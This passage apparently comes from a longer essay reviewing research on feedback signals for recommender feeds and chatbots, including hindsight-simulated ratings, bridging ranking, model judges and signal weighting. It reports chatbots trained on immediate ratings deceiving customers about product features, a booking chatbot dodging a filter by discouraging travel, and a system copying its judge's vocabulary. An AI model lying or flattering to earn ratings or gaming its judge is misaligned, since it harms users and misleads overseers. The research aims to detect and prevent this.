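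*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, compared that question with two others, collecting between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each in 18 countries. One asked whether the video had been worth the user's time. The other asked how likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like it, and its answers best predicted whether people came back the next day. In a 14-day test, a ranking that used this question improved retention, engagement and content quality.

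The question about returning is the most useful to the company, but Christiano's proposal calls for something closer to the question about time well spent. A person who regrets spending every evening on an app can truthfully say they will be back tomorrow. People's average answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63, so habit could still explain much of the difference between them.

In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) explains that companies give teams short-term engagement targets mainly because those are easier to measure. He reports that in the long run, ranking by engagement typically raises the number of daily users by 1–9% compared with a chronological feed. If so, companies have a much stronger reason to adopt survey questions that predict return visits than questions that detect regret.

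The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by experts on recommender systems, argues that today's feeds and chronological feeds are not the only options, and recommends ranking for long-term value to users. Christiano's critics would ask who measures that value, since a company can easily take it to mean retention.

### Approval from people who disagree

Surveying individual users about what they want to see does not protect groups they dislike. In the Twitter audit, a feed of the posts that people said they wanted contained about as many attacks on the other side as Twitter's own ranking did. Bridging-based ranking instead promotes posts that people in different camps approve of.

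Suppose that half the onlookers in the discussion group support one side of the quarrel and half support the other. The quarrel adds 9 points to the rating from the winner's supporters and 1 point to the rating from the loser's, which averages to the usual 5. The baiting question then scores 13 with the winner's supporters and 5 with the loser's. If the program uses only the rating from the less pleased side, the baiting question gets 5 and loses to the careful question, which gets 7 from both.

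The rule fails if the quarrel amuses both camps equally, because the baiting question then gets 9 from each. The heated question also passes, because its quality of 8 plus the losers' 1 point makes 9. Bridging removes the reward for pleasing one side at the other's expense, but it can still reward humiliating someone if both camps enjoy it.

In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen tested several rankings in an experiment with 1,500 people and measured how accurate their beliefs became and how far they agreed. Participants liked the posts that a personalised engagement ranking chose for them, but formed more polarised and less accurate beliefs than under any other ranking. A summary in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) says that bridging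 can promote consensus, but the paper's abstract reports only "partial support" for that hypothesis.

The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Three of its five rankings promoted certain posts to try to bridge political divides, using different methods.

| Ranking | How it chose posts | Fall in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Promote bridging posts | A classifier looked for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
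| Promote bridging posts and demote toxic ones | The same, minus points for insults, moral outrage and similar qualities | 0.042 standard deviations |
| Diverse approval | A language model predicted which political posts both average Republicans and average Democrats would value | Not significant |

The second ranking also produced no significant drop in how people rated their experience on the platforms. But the differences between the first two rankings are too small to separate from chance, so the experiment can't show that demoting toxic posts was what mattered. A ranking that added reliable news did as well, at 0.044, without selecting for agreement.

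None of the three rankings measured real approval from both sides. The first two were based on a tone expected to bridge divides, and the third on a model's prediction of what two imaginary readers would like. Publishers could learn to write compassionately about opponents they are still attacking. This tactic would be harder to use if the rankings required the opponents' approval.

### Rating after the consequences

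People also judge too early. The simulated travellers in Williams and colleagues' experiments rated the chatbot highly for a false booking confirmation because they had not yet reached the airport. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (*RLHS*), in which a model simulates the outcome and people see it before giving a rating. Nobody has to wait for the real outcome or be harmed by it.

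In their main setting, a chatbot advises a customer who needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the customer knows only what it reports. The customer then buys one or none. The true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable set was available for $1,000 gives a utility of 0.8.

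Suppose no television on offer has 8K resolution, but the chatbot persuades the customer that there is a 90% chance that a cheap one does. The customer buys it, expecting a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but gets −1. With an honest chatbot, the customer would buy nothing and get 0. If customers rate the chatbot before delivery, lying earns a higher rating than honesty (0.8 against 0). If they rate it after delivery, lying earns a lower one (−1 against 0).

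The paper calls an immediate rating a foresight value. It averages over what the rater believes about the world after the conversation, written b(s | z), where s is the state of the world and z is the rater's state of mind. A hindsight value replaces b(s | z) with the beliefs of a separate outcome model that has not seen the conversation. The chatbot can change z through what it says, but this doesn't affect the outcome model's beliefs. The outcome model may still be wrong about televisions, but the chatbot cannot influence those errors to get a higher rating.

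Liang and colleagues also prove that a longer look ahead makes ratings more reliable. If the rater sees N further steps, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the comparison between two chatbots is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in a step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the error can be as large as 9 with no look ahead, about 1.1 after 20 steps and under 0.05 after 50. This guarantee assumes that distant consequences matter less, which suits televisions better than cigarettes.

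The researchers trained small open models on 10,000 comparisons per task. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| What the rater knew | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Whether the product met the requirement | 0.41 | 0.18 |
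| The same, but with the small chatbot's own model simulating the outcome | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The first chatbot received almost perfect ratings, but at least 71% of its customers must have bought something unsuitable, because only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility. In the last row, a much weaker simulator still gave most of the benefit.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with versions of Llama-3-8B trained in the two ways. Each person chose what to buy, rated the chatbot, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product.

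| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a company that collected only first ratings would see no reason to prefer either. People who used the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Training on hindsight ratings also helped on one benchmark outside the shop, where it lowered the measured rate of sycophancy from the original model's 68.5% to 66.7%. Training on immediate ratings raised it to 70.0%.

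The shopping task has a clear right answer that the customer discovers on delivery, but most advice has no such answer. Customers who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot that talked someone out of buying a suitable television would not be corrected. The same is true of the booking chatbot that learned to discourage people from travelling, because people can't look back on a trip they didn't take unless a simulator also shows them what they missed.

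Hindsight also seems to conflict with MONA, in which the organiser has to predict later effects because waiting for later ratings would reward the program for cultivating a taste for quarrels. But hindsight suits facts that the chatbot can't change, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, while MONA suits effects on the rater, such as a taste for quarrels, because these would also change the later ratings.

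### The people nobody asked

Suppose the onlookers' tastes stay the same but the organiser asks for ratings a week later. The fun of the quarrel has worn off by then, so its bonus has shrunk from 5 points to 1. The baiting question now scores 4 + 1 = 5 and loses to the careful question's 7. The heated but worthwhile question scores 8 + 1 = 9 and still wins, because the two members who quarrelled still do not rate the day.

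The organiser could ask them too. Suppose their hurt has not faded, so they rate a question at its quality minus the 3 points they lost, and suppose there are ten onlookers.

| Whose ratings count | Careful | Baiting | Heated but worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onlookers, the same evening | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| Onlookers, a week later | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Everyone, a week later, averaged | 7 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| The less satisfied group, a week later | 7 | 1 | 5 |

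Including the two affected people in an ordinary average hardly changes the result, because the ten contented onlookers outweigh them. The heated question would lose only if there were fewer than two onlookers. The organiser has to count the affected people as a separate group, as in the last row, where a question scores no higher than the rating from the group that liked it least.

That rule gives the affected people nearly a veto, which can suppress fair criticism. When the group explained why a member's recipe for preserves was unsafe, the discussion had quality 9 and left her 3 points worse off that evening. She would have rated it 6 then, so it would have lost to a careful question. If her hurt has faded to 1 point a week later, she rates it 8 and it wins. The heated question stays blocked as long as the two who quarrelled are still more than 1 point worse off. Waiting would therefore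 help separate useful criticism from injury if people get over the criticism faster.

Facebook came fairly close to this idea when it surveyed users about whether posts were good or bad for the world. The Information quotes a New York Times account of what followed. Users were more likely to rate a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people, which alarmed some employees. The team trained a model to predict that rating and moved such posts down the feed. In early tests, users saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often, a measure executives watched closely.

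The survey asked readers to consider other people, but it didn't ask the people the posts attacked. Readers may judge an attack on a group they dislike to be good for the world. The survey was easy to run, though, because the platform already had the readers' attention.

Asking the injured party is harder. If a user complains to a chatbot about a flatmate, the company cannot ask the flatmate to rate the reply without revealing the conversation. Volunteers could act out both sides of a dispute, or a simulator like the one in RLHS could predict how the flatmate would react. Both would be easier than finding the real person, but a simulator given only the user's account would have to guess the flatmate's side of the story.

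### Models as judges

Companies already use language models in place of many human raters. Models are cheap, do not tire and can read long conversations. Liang and colleagues note that earlier studies found that training on models' feedback works about as well as training on people's. But a judge that closely imitates human ratings may also repeat human mistakes.

Their own experiment is a good test of this. The judge in the first row of the earlier table was a model with ten times as many parameters as the chatbot it rated. It gave the chatbot nearly perfect marks for lying, because its only information about the televisions came from the chatbot. Telling the same judge whether the product met the requirement was enough for training to produce a chatbot that helped its customers.

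Style can also sway a model judge, as it did when the system in Wahi's report adopted its judge's vocabulary. Judging in hindsight would not correct this bias, because the judge scores that vocabulary higher whatever the outcome. One case cannot show how common the problem is, but it shows that flattery can still work when a model replaces human judges, if the system learns what the new judge rewards.

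A model can, however, apply a rule that a human rater would forget or ignore. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers against written principles, and developers train a reward model on its judgements. A principle can protect people who never give ratings. For example, it can require the model to check whether an absent flatmate would recognise the user's account as fair, which a pleased user has no reason to do.

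In the discussion group, the organiser could have a model judge each transcript and give no credit for how entertaining a quarrel is. Like a path-specific objective, this would stop the baiting question but not the heated one, so she would need a second principle against hurting members, and the model would have to detect when they were hurt. It could easily notice two people trading insults, but someone who has gone quiet might be hurt or just busy.

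Written principles also leave gaps, like the one that let the booking chatbot discourage travel after a filter had stopped its false confirmations. They are more useful when designers can revise them after seeing how a system gets around them.

Model judges also lack some information that users have. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a strong model often failed to prefer the answer that had fixed a user's problem. A sensible division of work would have the user report whether the answer solved the problem and the model check for harms the user would not mind.

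### Choosing which signals to trust

Designers who collect several signals must decide how much weight to give each. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) gives a formal model of this choice.

In the model, two producers compete to rank first with one user, who would value one producer's item more than the other's on reflection. For each behaviour, such as a click or a like, the platform predicts

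y = v + b + ξ + e.

Here v is the item's true value to the user, and b is a bias towards that behaviour for that item, such as the pull of a headline. ξ is noise from predicting with limited data, and e is the producer's effort to provoke the behaviour without improving the item. The platform ranks items by a weighted sum of these predictions, as X does.

Behaviours such as likes and comments can differ in three ways. Value-faithfulness is how much more of the behaviour the better of two items attracts, leaving out noise and effort. Variance measures the noise. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for producers to provoke the behaviour. The best weights for the user are proportional to faithfulness divided by variance. If comments have a faithfulness of 3 and a variance of 6, and likes have a faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1, the ratios are 0.5 and 1. Likes should then get twice the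 weight of comments, although comments are more value-faithful.

This helps explain why companies have moved in opposite directions. YouTube put less weight on views and more on likes and dislikes, partly to curb clickbait titles. Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on their ratings, because it had far more data on viewing. Survey answers are an extreme case of a faithful but scarce signal, so Meta trains a model to predict them.

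Strategy-robustness has no effect on the weights that are best for users. Both producers find a behaviour equally hard to provoke, so they put in the same effort and neither gains on the other. That effort is wasted, so the weights that are best for producers do favour behaviours that are hard to provoke. The result for users assumes that provoking comments doesn't change an item's value and that all producers find it equally easy. The Facebook case contradicts both assumptions. BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make worse content, and a publisher with no reputation to protect can bait readers more easily than a careful one. Without these assumptions, users would benefit from robust signals too.

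The researchers tested their formula on links from a dataset of about 70 million that Facebook users had shared. They ranked each month's links in 2017 by the predicted chance of six reactions, using weights calculated from the previous month. They assumed that a "love" reaction showed a user valued a link, and they valued every other reaction by its correlation with love. For comparison, they ranked the links by Facebook's own weights, which counted every reaction other than a like as five likes.

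The formula's weights produced more value by this measure than Facebook's weights. They also beat weights based on faithfulness alone, because they allowed for noise. The top links contained less misinformation and came from better sources, which is encouraging because the researchers had not aimed at either and the score included neither. But the test re-ranked links that publishers had already written for another formula. If Facebook had announced that it would reward love reactions, publishers would have tried to elicit them, and the researchers acknowledge that such responses remain difficult to measure.

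The discussion group shows how a signal can stop being faithful. The same-evening rating has a faithfulness of 7 − 9 = −2 between the careful question and the baiting one, and the rating a week later has 7 − 5 = 2. If the organiser takes a weighted sum of the two ratings, the careful question wins whenever the later rating has the greater weight. If she had checked the same-evening rating on a month of ordinary questions, none of which caused a quarrel, it would have tracked quality perfectly. But maximising the rating pushes the program toward questions where the rating doesn't track quality, so she has to measure faithfulness again on the questions the program now asks.
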